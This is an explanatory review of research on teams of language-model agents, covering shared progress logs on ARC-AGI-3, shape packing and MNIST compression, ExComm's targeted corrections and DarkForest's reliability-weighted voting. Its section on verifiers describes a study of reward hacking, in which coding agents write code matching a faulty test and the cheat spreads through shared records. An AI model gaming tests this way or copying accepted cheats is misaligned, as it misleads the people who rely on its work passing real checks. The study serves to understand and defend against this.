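The first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games where players must work out the controls, the rules and the goal for themselves. The 25 public games have 6 to 10 levels each. The agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced twice. Each agent played its own copy of the game with a limited number of moves per level, and a team solved a game if any member cleared every level.

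For the independent baseline, the researchers ran 64 agents alone on each game. If s of n runs succeed, the chance that at least one success appears among k runs picked at random is

best of k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs from n. On a game called FT09, 6 of the 64 runs succeeded, or 9.4%. There are 41,664 ways to pick three runs from 64, and 30,856 of them, or 74.1%, contain no success. The best of three independent agents therefore solves FT09 25.9% of the time. Teams of three that communicated solved it 90% of the time.

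Over all 25 games, teams of three solved 4.6%, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2%. By the same formula, it takes about 13 independent agents to match the team of three and about 33 to match the team of five. The published percentages are enough to work out where the last of these figures comes from:

| Game | Successes in 64 solo runs | Best of 5 independent | Best of 33 independent | Team of 5 |
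|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 6 | 39.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 1 | 7.8% | 51.6% | 20% |
| SB26 | 1 | 7.8% | 51.6% | 15% |
| Average of all 25 games | | 2.2% | 8.1% | 8.0% |

The team's advantage comes almost entirely from FT09 and LP85. With 20 team trials per game, its lead over five independent agents on AR25 and SB26 could be chance. The 33 independent agents reach the same average by solving different games, and much of that average comes from one successful solo run on each of AR25 and SB26, so the figure of 33 is very rough. The result on LP85 is more reliable, because 13 of 20 teams solved the game and none of the 64 solo agents did.

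Extra computation does not explain the difference. Teams of five used nearly twice as many output tokens as five independent agents, but by the formula ten independent agents would solve only 3.9% of games. A single agent with five times the usual number of moves never finished SB26, and its success rate on LP85 peaked at 10%.

These games suit open sharing unusually well. Their rules are deterministic, so moves that clear a level for one agent should also work for its teammates. Agents also can't mistake a cleared level for a failure. The software made faster agents wait for slower ones at set points, which gave the agents time to read one another's notes before they used up their moves.

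The newest models leave almost nothing for a team to add on this benchmark. ARC Prize, which runs it, lists scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize also gives credit for using few moves, so these scores are not directly comparable with Park's solve rates. Good memory can matter even for an agent working alone. ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes and 99.9% when it could also keep its earlier reasoning.

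### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

In the second task, agents wrote a program that packs shapes of up to ten squares into the smallest possible rectangle. A scorer ran each version on 70 hidden cases and returned the average share of the rectangle that the shapes filled. The best of 20 teams of three Sonnet 4.6 agents reached 0.945 in three hours, while the best of 60 solo agents reached 0.883. Four agents with shared notes and web search set the previous record of 0.894 in *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

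The winning team's log shows how the agents built on each other's work. The team's first methods placed each shape as low as possible and stalled near 0.80 because they left gaps that later shapes could not fill. One agent proposed choosing the position where a shape touches the most occupied squares, but its own version was slow and barely raised the score. A log that kept only successful attempts would have left out this idea, which became the basis of the winning method. A teammate rebuilt it from the message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation, which took the score past 0.90. A third agent then counted contact with the walls of the box as well.

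When runs could last 72 hours, teams of four again did better than solo agents, with 0.922 against 0.893 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.910 against 0.891 for Sonnet 4.6. But Park and colleagues report only the best run in each condition, and each model had two long team runs. Sonnet teams did better in three hours than in 72, presumably because there were 20 short runs and so more chances of an exceptional one. The typical benefit of sharing may be smaller than the gaps between these best runs.

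The third task was to build the smallest program that recognises at least 99.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of images. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a generation behind the current GPT-6 models, worked for 96 hours. The team produced a classifier of 1,957 bytes, while the best of four agents working independently produced one of 3,160 bytes.

The agents began with four different designs. One of them built a 5,329-byte network that reuses the same small set of filters nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. They then worked on separate parts of it. Later, one agent's version was 1,993 bytes when the team's best was 1,970. The agent kept its version, combined it with a teammate's smaller scoring layer, and reached 1,959. Another agent reordered some of the data to save the last two bytes. The team had lost most of its diversity in architecture,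 but the remaining differences were enough for it to keep improving.

The team was run only once, so luck may account for some of the gap. Its classifier also beat the 2,461-byte classifier that Park and colleagues call the best-known human solution, but they made that one themselves by compressing an open-source model from 2024. Agents could submit to the hidden test repeatedly and keep whichever version happened to pass. The final classifier recognised 9,941 of the 10,000 test images, one more than it needed. The independent agents could also resubmit, so this does not explain the team's lead.

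### Verified progress sharing

Park and colleagues call the mechanism verified progress sharing. Once a verifier confirms an improvement, every agent can continue from it. Suppose a task has several stages, and each agent would take a different time to get through each one. Then

time for independent agents = the smallest of the agents' total times

time for a team = the sum of the fastest times at each stage

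For example, suppose one agent needs one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while another needs four and two. Each takes six hours alone, but together they take three: one for the first stage and two for the second. The more stages there are, the less likely any single agent is to be quick at all of them.

The team still needs diversity after each breakthrough. Suppose a task has five stages, each taking a lone agent an hour on average, and discoveries arrive at random at a constant rate. A lone agent takes five hours on average, and a team of five pursuing different ideas takes one. If the five agents pursue only two distinct ideas at a time, the team's average rises to 2.5 hours.

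This model ignores the time agents spend reading the log and setting up. Independent agents did better than sharing agents on ARC-AGI-3 until each had written about 400,000 tokens, and on the classifier for about the first hour. When five agents had to split one agent's allowance of moves, they did worse on both games tested than that agent would have done alone.

A team also gains nothing in this model if the task has only one verifiable stage, because the two formulas then give the same time. This may be why communication did not beat independent attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The official grader runs only at the end, so agents often can't tell which of two partial solutions is better. For example, one task asks for a working mailing list, but the check available to agents tests whether people can subscribe, not whether they receive announcements.

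On these tasks, a single Sonnet 4.6 agent passed 52.5%, a team of two passed 60.7%, and at least one of two independent agents passed 62.4%. The last two figures differ by the equivalent of one or two tasks. The comparison also favours the independent agents, who passed if either succeeded, whereas the team had to submit one result. A user who could not tell which independent attempt was right would do worse than 62.4%. These results are therefore weak evidence against communication, but they do not show the large gains seen on the other tasks.

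### Evidence on the rules from other systems

Qu and colleagues found that four Claude Opus 4.6 agents that shared attempts and notes did better than the best of four independent agents on all three tasks. A single agent did worse on all three when they stopped it from writing notes, and on one task its program ran 19% slower. Part of a log's value therefore comes from letting agents look back at their own work. In one shared folder, agents listed designs that had never worked.

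Sharing results does not always help. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), a team that communicated beat independent agents by 13% on one task but did slightly worse on another. *AReaL-RSI* tested agents on making programs run faster, comparing independent agents, agents that shared their experience, and agents that both shared experience and had specialised roles. The agents with both sharing and roles produced the fastest program in all seven comparisons. In one comparison, the program took 0.52 milliseconds without sharing, 0.59 with sharing alone and 0.39 with both. This is the closest available evidence that agents should have different roles when they share results, though the experiment did not separate the effect of the roles from other changes.

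Letting one agent assign the jobs may be a mistake. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), teams of ten agents without a manager beat the best of ten independent agents on 8 of 12 tasks. Teams with a manager did worse than both on three tasks. Within the first hour, agents in the teams without a manager started tagging forum posts with labels such as WIN and FAIL.

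An instruction to be different can also fail. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents training a language model all chose the same main data source within the first hour, and none compared it with another. Later attempts to diversify failed. The agents were identical, so they might have made the same choice without reading each other's files. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines a run of CORAL in which two agents built the same two features within 13 minutes. The second time, one agent had announced its plan in the notes, but the other did not reread them before starting. A claimed slot prevents such duplication only if agents update and check their claims throughout the task.

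### Searches that don't build on earlier results

Verified progress sharing should matter less if each discovery stands alone. Anthropic gave 45 agents a common forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced, the results were:

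| | Flaws found | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million |

The agents with a forum found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents. However, they could search anywhere, while the independent agents were told to search only the core code of each project. About half of the 266 flaws were outside that code, and within it the two methods found a comparable number of flaws per token. The experiment therefore shows that agents can do well when they choose where to look, but it doesn't show how much they gained from talking on the forum.

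Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The independent agents found nine that the much larger search missed, so a developer who wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to run both. The agents with a forum also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which could save work over a longer search.

In *The Weight of Teamwork* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents looking for scientific laws gained little from building on each other's formulas. Five agents each had ten turns to find a formula that fit a set of data, for a total of 50 model calls per problem. Depending on the setup, they worked independently, read the latest message from one neighbour in a ring, exchanged messages through a hub, or read messages from all the other four agents.

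A program then picked the formula with the smallest error on the training data, and the researchers scored it on new data. Each tenfold drop in error raises the score by 1. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, the ring scored 0.33 below independent work over 100 problems, which means its error was about twice as large. The hub scored 0.03 above independent work and the fully connected team 0.10 above, but both differences could be due to chance. Ten independent agents with five turns each scored 0.70 above one agent with 50 turns, the largest gain in the study. Most of the formulas were still poor, and even with ten independent agents, only 38 of 100 fitted the new data better than simply predicting the average.

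Communication also reduced diversity, which Shi and colleagues measured by counting the different forms of equation that a team proposed for each problem. The median was 8.5 for independent agents, 7 for the fully connected team, 5 for the team with a hub and 2 for the ring.

How the team chose its answer mattered more than whether all its members could talk to each other. When the program picked only from the last round's formulas, the fully connected team scored 0.75 below independent work instead of 0.10 above it. A team should therefore keep every candidate and its score, much as Park's packing task kept the best submission.

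The two studies' results may differ because Shi's agents received no automatic scores. They read each other's formulas and reasoning but could not easily tell which formulas deserved attention. However, Shi's agents also used models that were weaker or had reasoning switched off, and they had far less time. GPT-5.6 Terra, tested without reasoning on 41 problems, again did worse in a ring, and its results in the other arrangements were unclear. Shi and colleagues recommend testing messages that include scores, which would show whether the scores make the difference.

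### When the verifier accepts a shortcut

A faulty verifier can reject good work or accept bad work. The verifier in Xu and colleagues' proof search rejected good work, and they compare the false rejections in the search's shared memory to a poisoning attack without an attacker. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on coding agents to test what happens after a verifier accepts bad work.

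Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The prompt told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer, and the system labelled that code "accepted".

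Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model from July 2026. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 solo agents that read the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it.

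Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

All three models are at least one generation behind current ones. Claude Opus 5.5, which is much closer to the frontier, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So the problem is not inevitable, though Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and only on programming.

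Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission to copy a cheat. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the agent responsible, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But agents can also learn a working method from the code, which may be why so many copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. A bad result that a verifier catches may therefore still spread if it stays in the log.

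Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid planted one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

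Warnings worked best before the system had accepted anything. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one the system had accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Putting the warning in the record instead of the chat made little difference to cheating. When an honest agent wrote a note about the problem above its own code there, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note.

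Park's rule of adopting only measured, reproduced improvements would not stop this kind of shortcut, because a cheat that passes the test is a measured improvement that anyone can reproduce. In the packing and classifier tasks, the researchers kept the test data where agents could not read it, which made the scores much harder to game. Vaid similarly recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure honest agents' warnings arrive before then. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the log would stop them from spreading.

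## Corrections sent only to agents whose beliefs conflict

In ExComm, a system from May 2026, agents never see each other's work, unlike agents that share a log. A central program reads the work, looks for contradictions, and writes only to the agents that made the contradictory claims. *ExComm* (2026) calls this exploration-stage communication because the messages arrive while agents are still gathering facts and none of them has a final answer.

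### From a contradiction to a correction

Each agent keeps two documents. Its belief document lists the facts it has so far, and its plan lists the steps it has taken and those still to come. The agent picks a task from the plan, works on it with its tools, adds what it learned to its beliefs and revises the plan if necessary. After each such step, a consistency module does the following:

1. It compares all the belief documents and lists claims that cannot both be true.
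2. It investigates each conflict with its own tools, such as a code runner or web search.
3. It writes a record containing the rival claims, the claim it found to be correct and how it checked.
4. It sends the record only to the agents that made the claims. They append it to their beliefs as an outside suggestion that may itself be wrong.

A second module reads all the plans. If two are too similar or a plausible approach is untried, it tells an agent to change its plan. Each agent gets at most one such instruction per step and must follow it.

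Suppose three agents have to work out how many passengers a ferry could carry per day in January 1995, which means multiplying its capacity by its daily crossings. Agent A has read in an encyclopedia that the ferry held 400 people. Agent B has found 340 in an old brochure. Agent C has not looked up the capacity but believes, based on a timetable, that the ferry made eight crossings a day. The consistency module detects that A and B disagree, checks a register of ships, and finds that a refit in 1998 raised the capacity from 340 to 400. It sends this finding to A and B but not to C, whose belief about crossings doesn't conflict with it. A's document now contains both its original figure and a note that the figure for 1995 should be 340, with the reason.

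C is also wrong, because its timetable is for the summer. No other agent has a belief about the crossings yet, so the module has nothing to compare C's figure with. But A and B both plan to look for a timetable in the same newspaper archive, and the second module tells B to try the harbour's records instead. A finds the summer timetable in the archive, while B learns from the harbour's records that the ferry made only five crossings a day in winter. At the next check, B's figure of five conflicts with the eight that A and C believe. If B had searched the archive too, all three would have agreed on the wrong number.

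The module appends corrections instead of overwriting beliefs mainly because it can be wrong. If it overwrote a right belief with a wrong one, all the agents involved would hold the same false belief, and the next check would find no conflict. On one GAIA question, the module confused two units and issued a faulty correction to a valid calculation. The agents still had their own working next to the correction, noticed the mistake and answered correctly.

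The drawback is that the wrong belief also stays in the document, and agents often keep acting on wrong beliefs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs. In 34 of them there was some response to a problem, usually a retry or a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the agent's next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. ExComm's record at least identifies the disputed belief and includes the evidence against it. Gong and colleagues compared several kinds of warning and found that this kind helped receivers most.

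### Errors that nobody contradicts

ExComm can work only if agents' errors tend to contradict something a teammate believes. To find out whether they do, the researchers ran four independent copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, on two benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students. GAIA contains questions that require web searches, files and code, at three levels of difficulty. Three models, one of them Flash-Lite itself, then identified the agents' errors and compared each with what the other agents believed at the same step:

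| When one agent made an error | AIME | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent held a conflicting claim | 71.5% | 67.0% |
| No other agent had a view on it | 22.9% | 19.4% |
| All the other agents made the same error | 5.6% | 13.6% |

The first row is an upper limit on how many errors the consistency module could find by comparing beliefs, because it counts contradictions that existed, whether or not the module would detect them. In some cases both claims were wrong, so the module can't always get the right answer by choosing between the agents. The researchers don't report how accurate the module's own verdicts are.

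More diverse plans should reduce the errors in the last row but could increase those in the middle row, because agents that pursue completely different approaches may have few facts in common to compare. In the ferry example, the instruction worked because it sent B to a different source for the same fact.

How many errors agents share also depends on the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. If two models were both wrong, they would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so substantially more often than that, and two closely related Llama models did so 97% of the time. More accurate models were more likely to share their errors. A team of stronger agents will make fewer mistakes, but comparing beliefs may catch a smaller share of them.

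A conflict can also be misleading when the agents' errors point the same way. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates and found that the errors of two answers from the same small model had a correlation of 0.906. When n estimates have equally large errors and every pair has correlation r, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

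n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.906, thirty estimates are worth only 1.1. Two agents running on such a model might give different numbers and so trigger a check, but both numbers would probably be too high or both too low. The module would have to find a third number for itself.

Mixing model families reduces the problem. The correlation between different models was 0.591. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 difficult science questions and on none of 530 maths problems. In one of the six, all four gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram. ExComm's experiments used copies of one model, so they don't show how much a mixed team would help.

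### Four agents with corrections, or eight without

The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from 2026. Both are far behind the strongest models of December 2026. Each team answered by majority vote, and the table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the three levels of GAIA:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.1% | 49.2% |
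| Four independent agents | 39.8% | 56.7% |
| Four independent agents that review their own work | 39.4% | 57.3% |
| Tree search | 40.5% | 52.4% |
| ExComm with four agents | 46.2% | 62.3% |

Tree search extends several lines of reasoning at once and keeps the most promising. ExComm beat the best baseline by 5.7 points with Gemini and 5.0 with Qwen, and it scored highest on every benchmark with both models. Some of the leads were small, such as 0.8 points with Gemini on GAIA level 2, where the researchers used only 50 questions. With Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from 2025, ExComm averaged 63.0%, against 59.5% for the best baseline.

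But four ExComm agents use more computation than four independent ones, because they also run the two modules. Eight independent Gemini agents averaged 44.7%, which cuts ExComm's lead to 1.5 points. According to *ExComm*, the four-agent version still cost less than the eight-agent baselines, but it was slower, taking a median of 10.45 minutes per problem against 7.94 for eight independent agents. A developer who cares mainly about speed could reasonably choose the independent agents. ExComm's lead was larger when both had eight agents, at 50.5% to 44.7%, though ExComm again used more computation.

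The researchers also adapted debate and Mixture-of-Agents so that agents exchanged intermediate work throughout a task. These are the averages with four Gemini agents:

| | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.0% | 53.0 |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 42.6% | 4.2 |
| ExComm | 46.2% | 60.5 |

The diversity score is 100 minus Self-BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences the agents' texts share. Mixture-of-Agents scores so low because this version merges the agents' work at each exchange and has all of them continue from the result. This did not always hurt performance, as Mixture-of-Agents scored 34.0% on GAIA level 2, against 30.8% for ExComm.

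These scores show that ExComm's agents wrote less similar texts than agents that read each other's work. The paper gives no score for independent agents, so it is unclear whether ExComm's messages reduce diversity. Wording is also a poor guide to an agent's approach, because two agents can describe the same search in different words.

*Ask on Demand* (2026), which studies agents that put targeted questions to each other, uses a more direct measure. It records which resources each agent opened, such as the product pages of an online shop. For each pair of agents, it calculates

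distance = 1 − resources both opened / resources either opened

and then averages over all pairs. If two agents open ten pages between them and four of those are the same, the distance is 0.6. Rewording a search would not change this score. A team could still raise it by opening irrelevant pages, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy.

### What each part adds

The researchers added ExComm's parts one at a time, using four Gemini agents. They also measured error recovery, the share of errors that an agent corrected before giving its final answer:

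| | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: recovery | GAIA level 3: accuracy | GAIA level 3: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 65.3% | 32.6% | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| With corrections that overwrite beliefs | 68.3% | 33.5% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| With appended corrections instead | 71.4% | 33.6% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| With diversification as well | 72.5% | 50.6% | 14.8% | 25.6% |

On GAIA level 3, corrections that overwrote beliefs lowered accuracy from 9.0% to 8.0%. The researchers suggest that such corrections make agents too alike when there are many possible approaches. This is plausible, but GAIA's public set has only 26 questions at this level, so a one-point drop over three runs is about one answer, which is too little to prove it. Appending corrections did only modestly better than overwriting beliefs, by 3.1 points on AIME and 1.3 on GAIA level 3. The argument about a faulty module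 is a stronger reason to append.

Diversification helped most on GAIA level 3, where it added 5.5 points of accuracy. On AIME it added only 1.1 points, after appended corrections had already added 6.1. This would make sense if most errors on maths competition problems are slips in calculation, which running code can catch, while most errors on the hardest GAIA questions come from looking in the wrong place.

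More surprisingly, appended corrections, which are meant to help agents recover from errors, raised recovery on AIME by only one point. Changing the agents' plans then raised it by another 17. Perhaps agents with different plans produce more conflicts for the consistency module to resolve, as in the ferry example. Or perhaps an agent that has to start a new approach drops its old error without needing a correction. The researchers did not test plan changes without corrections, which would distinguish between these explanations.

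Across all five benchmarks, recovery with Gemini was 38.7%, compared with 19.9% for the best baseline. With Qwen the gap was much smaller, 61.8% to 57.7%. These figures are not fully independent of the accuracy results, because the models that judged recovery saw the reference solution and were instructed to find at least one unrecovered error behind every wrong final answer. A method that gets more answers right will therefore tend to score higher on recovery too.

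### How soon to correct an error

ExComm checks for conflicts after every step. Checking only after the agents finish would use less compute, but by then an error may be harder to see. In the failed runs with timing data from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the error typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and its visible effect came much later.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tracked errors through four agents that worked in sequence to write financial reports. A researcher extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated growth rates and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for consistency. Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the researcher's output. GPT-4o, without access to the correct figures, flagged 72.0% of them in that output but only 50.9% in the reviewer's. A reader can easily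 compare a false cost of $71.2 billion with a company's accounts, but has to work backwards to find it once the analyst has turned it into a growth rate and the writer has turned that into a remark about supply problems.

They then ran the relay with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a program that checked figures. Without checks, 60.7% of the false figures reached the final report, compared with 58.4% with one check at the end and 16.2% with a check after each handoff. This comparison exaggerates the importance of timing, because the check at the end could detect errors but not correct them. A system that sent a faulty report back for revision might do much better than 58.4%. The results of the individual checks are more informative. The first caught 75.4% of the false figures and all three together caught 76.9%, so almost all the benefit came from checking before other agents used the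 figures.

In 87 of 266 interventions (32.7%), the false figure disappeared but the next agent did not use the correct one, which left a gap in the report. Reports checked after every handoff also scored lower for internal consistency than those checked at the end (3.93 versus 4.44 out of 5).

Some evidence also suggests that corrections work better before agents have agreed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* compared failed debates with 500 successful ones, all between open-weight models that are now old. Mistakes in reasoning were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Agents agreed before checking enough in 71% of the failures and 20% of the successes. After agreeing early, they were 1.6 times as likely as usual to ignore a correction. These are associations, and difficult questions could cause both the early agreement and the failure. But they favour sending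 corrections during exploration, as ExComm does.

Agents often fix their own errors, which is a reason to wait before correcting them. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that used websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 (52%) without help, often within a few steps. The recovery rate was 33% for GPT-5 on web tasks and ranged from 46% to 66% for three other models on desktop tasks. All four models are older than those in use in December 2026. If these rates held elsewhere, about half of immediate corrections would be unnecessary. Duan and colleagues therefore recommend predicting which errors an agent will fail to fix and intervening only in those cases.

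How long a system can wait before correcting an error depends partly on whether other agents will read it. In Singh and Pawar's relay, the next agent builds on a false figure immediately. In ExComm, no other agent sees the error, so a delay of one or two steps would harm only the agent that made it. Checking less often would also save computation, but ExComm did not test less frequent checks.

### When a late correction makes things worse

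A late correction can do more than arrive after the damage. If it tells an agent how far to change a number, and the agent has already changed that number, the agent will overshoot. A standard model of delayed feedback shows when this becomes dangerous:

next error = current error − c × error d rounds earlier

Here c is the strength of the correction, and d is the delay. Suppose an agent's estimate is 100 too high and each correction removes 80% of the error, so c is 0.8. With no delay, the error falls to 20, then 4, then 0.8. Suppose instead that each correction is based on the estimate from two rounds earlier, and that the agent's estimate had not changed during those rounds. The first correction still reduces the error to 20. The next two are also based on the original error of 100, so each subtracts 80, taking the error to −60 and then −140. The estimate is far too low by the time the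 corrections reverse direction, and it later swings back past the truth to an error of +215, more than twice the original error.

The error dies out only if c is above zero and below a threshold:

largest stable correction = 2 × sin(180° / (4 × d + 2))

The threshold is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two and 0.28 with five. A correction of 0.8 is safe with a delay of one round but not two. At the threshold, the error oscillates with constant size, completing a cycle every 4 × d + 2 rounds, or every ten rounds if the delay is two.

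This result is about an equation, and it applies to language-model agents only as far as they follow such instructions. An agent that notices it has already changed its estimate can ignore the second correction. The problem would also require an unusual kind of message, such as "Lower your estimate by 80", which is harmful if the agent has just lowered its estimate. ExComm's records are statements like "the capacity in 1995 was 340", which is equally right whenever it arrives. A system that does send adjustments can avoid overshooting by stating which estimate each one refers to, so that agents can discard outdated ones.

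## Answers kept separate until a coordinator sees a summary

ExComm's agents receive corrections while they work. In DarkForest, a system from May 2026, agents receive nothing from each other at any point. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DarkForest*, have several agents answer the same question alone. A coordinator then reads a short summary of their answers and replies for the team:

1. **Answer.** Each agent answers the question without seeing any other agent's work.
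2. **Parse.** A program extracts each agent's final answer and stated confidence, and discards responses with no usable answer.
3. **Group.** The program puts answers into a standard form and groups those that match, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as one answer.
4. **Score.** Each group gets a score based on which agents support it and how reliable they have been.
5. **Disclose.** A disclosure rule sets what the coordinator may read. By default, this is the candidate answers, their supporters, the agents' confidence and the scores, but not the agents' reasoning.
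6. **Decide.** The coordinator, a language model, is called once. It can pick any candidate or write its own answer.
7. **Override.** If the coordinator rejects the top-scoring answer, a program restores it, but only if that answer has enough supporters, a large enough share of the total score (about two thirds by default) and a clear lead.

### A score that discounts agents who err together

The score replaces a simple count of votes:

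score of a group = pattern reliability × sum over its agents of (reliability × format penalty × correlation discount × confidence factor)

- **Reliability** is the share of labelled practice questions the agent got right. The program adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, so that a short test can't produce a score of 0% or 100%.
- **Pattern reliability** is the same calculation for all the times when exactly this set of agents backed an answer. If the set is too rare in the practice questions, the program uses a default value.
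- **The format penalty** is below 1 if the agent's response was malformed.
- **The correlation discount** is below 1 for agents that tend to make the same mistakes. For a pair, it is (accuracy when they agree − accuracy of the better one) / (1 − accuracy of the better one), with a minimum value.
- **The confidence factor** is 0.5 plus the agent's confidence, so even a completely confident agent counts only three times as much as one with no confidence.

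Here is an example with invented numbers. Agents 1 and 2 are each right 60% of the time, and both back answer A. Agent 3 is right 80% of the time and backs B. Because agents 1 and 2 often make the same mistakes, they are right only 70% of the time when they agree, so their discount is (0.7 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25. Suppose that all three responses are well formed, every agent is 50% confident, and both patterns of support have the default reliability of 0.5. Then

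A without the discount = 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.60

A with the discount = 0.5 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6) = 0.15

B = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

A wins the raw vote two to one and would also win on reliability alone. With the discount, B gets 73% of the total score and wins.

However, the formula discounts A's support too heavily. A would have scored 0.30 with agent 1 as its only supporter, so gaining a second supporter halves its score. Discounting only the second agent would avoid this. A would then score 0.375, and B would still win narrowly.

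B might deserve to win even if all three agents made independent errors. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the best weight for a model when its accuracy is known. If a question has K possible answers, the weight is

ln[(K − 1) × accuracy / (1 − accuracy)]

On a yes-or-no question, this gives agents 1 and 2 a weight of 0.41 each and agent 3 a weight of 1.39, so B wins. With four options, agents 1 and 2 get 1.50 each and agent 3 gets 2.48, so A wins. DarkForest's formula does not include the number of options.

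### Results on six benchmarks

Li and colleagues used three agents per question. For maths, programming, general knowledge and science, the agents were Qwen2.5-7B, its coding version and Mathstral 7B. For finance and law, they were Qwen2.5-7B and two specialised models, finance-Llama3-8B and Saul-7B. All are small and generations behind the models in use in December 2026.

The baselines included a majority vote over the same three answers, debate, Mixture-of-Agents and a single agent revising its own work. They also included ReConcile, a discussion that ends in a confidence-weighted vote, and two versions of Graph-of-Agents, which passes messages along a network.

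| | Questions | Majority vote | Debate | Best baseline | DarkForest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 500 | 71.8% | 57.4% | 71.8% (vote) | 76.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50 | 68.0% | 64.0% | 86.0% (Graph-of-Agents) | 84.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 2,100 | 53.0% | 55.9% | 55.9% (debate) | 58.4% |
| GPQA (science) | 198 | 40.4% | 35.9% | 40.4% (vote) | 39.9% |
| FinQA (finance), right result | 300 | 6.3% | 3.7% | 16.0% (Graph-of-Agents) | 15.7% |
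| FinQA, right calculation | 300 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 8.7% (Graph-of-Agents) | 11.3% |
| LegalBench | 500 | 65.0% | 57.6% | 69.0% (ReConcile) | 68.0% |

DarkForest led on three of the seven measures. It trailed by five questions on LegalBench and by one question on each of the other three. Its largest reported improvement, 30.7%, comes from only eight more correct calculations on FinQA (34 instead of 26). Its lead on MMLU-Pro is better evidence because that benchmark has 2,100 questions.

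DarkForest used up to 6.5 times fewer tokens than methods with heavy communication. On MMLU-Pro, for example, it used 5,900 tokens per question, compared with 24,600 for one version of Graph-of-Agents and 5,100 for voting.

### Most of the gain comes from knowing whom to trust

Li and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the system:

| | MATH | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Top-scoring answer, all agents weighted equally | 71.2% | 65.2% |
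| Top-scoring answer, agents weighted by reliability | 76.8% | 66.6% |
| Top-scoring answer, full formula | 76.8% | 67.2% |
| Full formula and coordinator, no override | 75.4% | 65.6% |
| Complete system | 76.8% | 68.0% |

On MATH, the whole improvement comes from weighting agents by their reliability. The formula's other terms, including the correlation discount, add nothing on MATH and only 0.6 points (three questions) on LegalBench.

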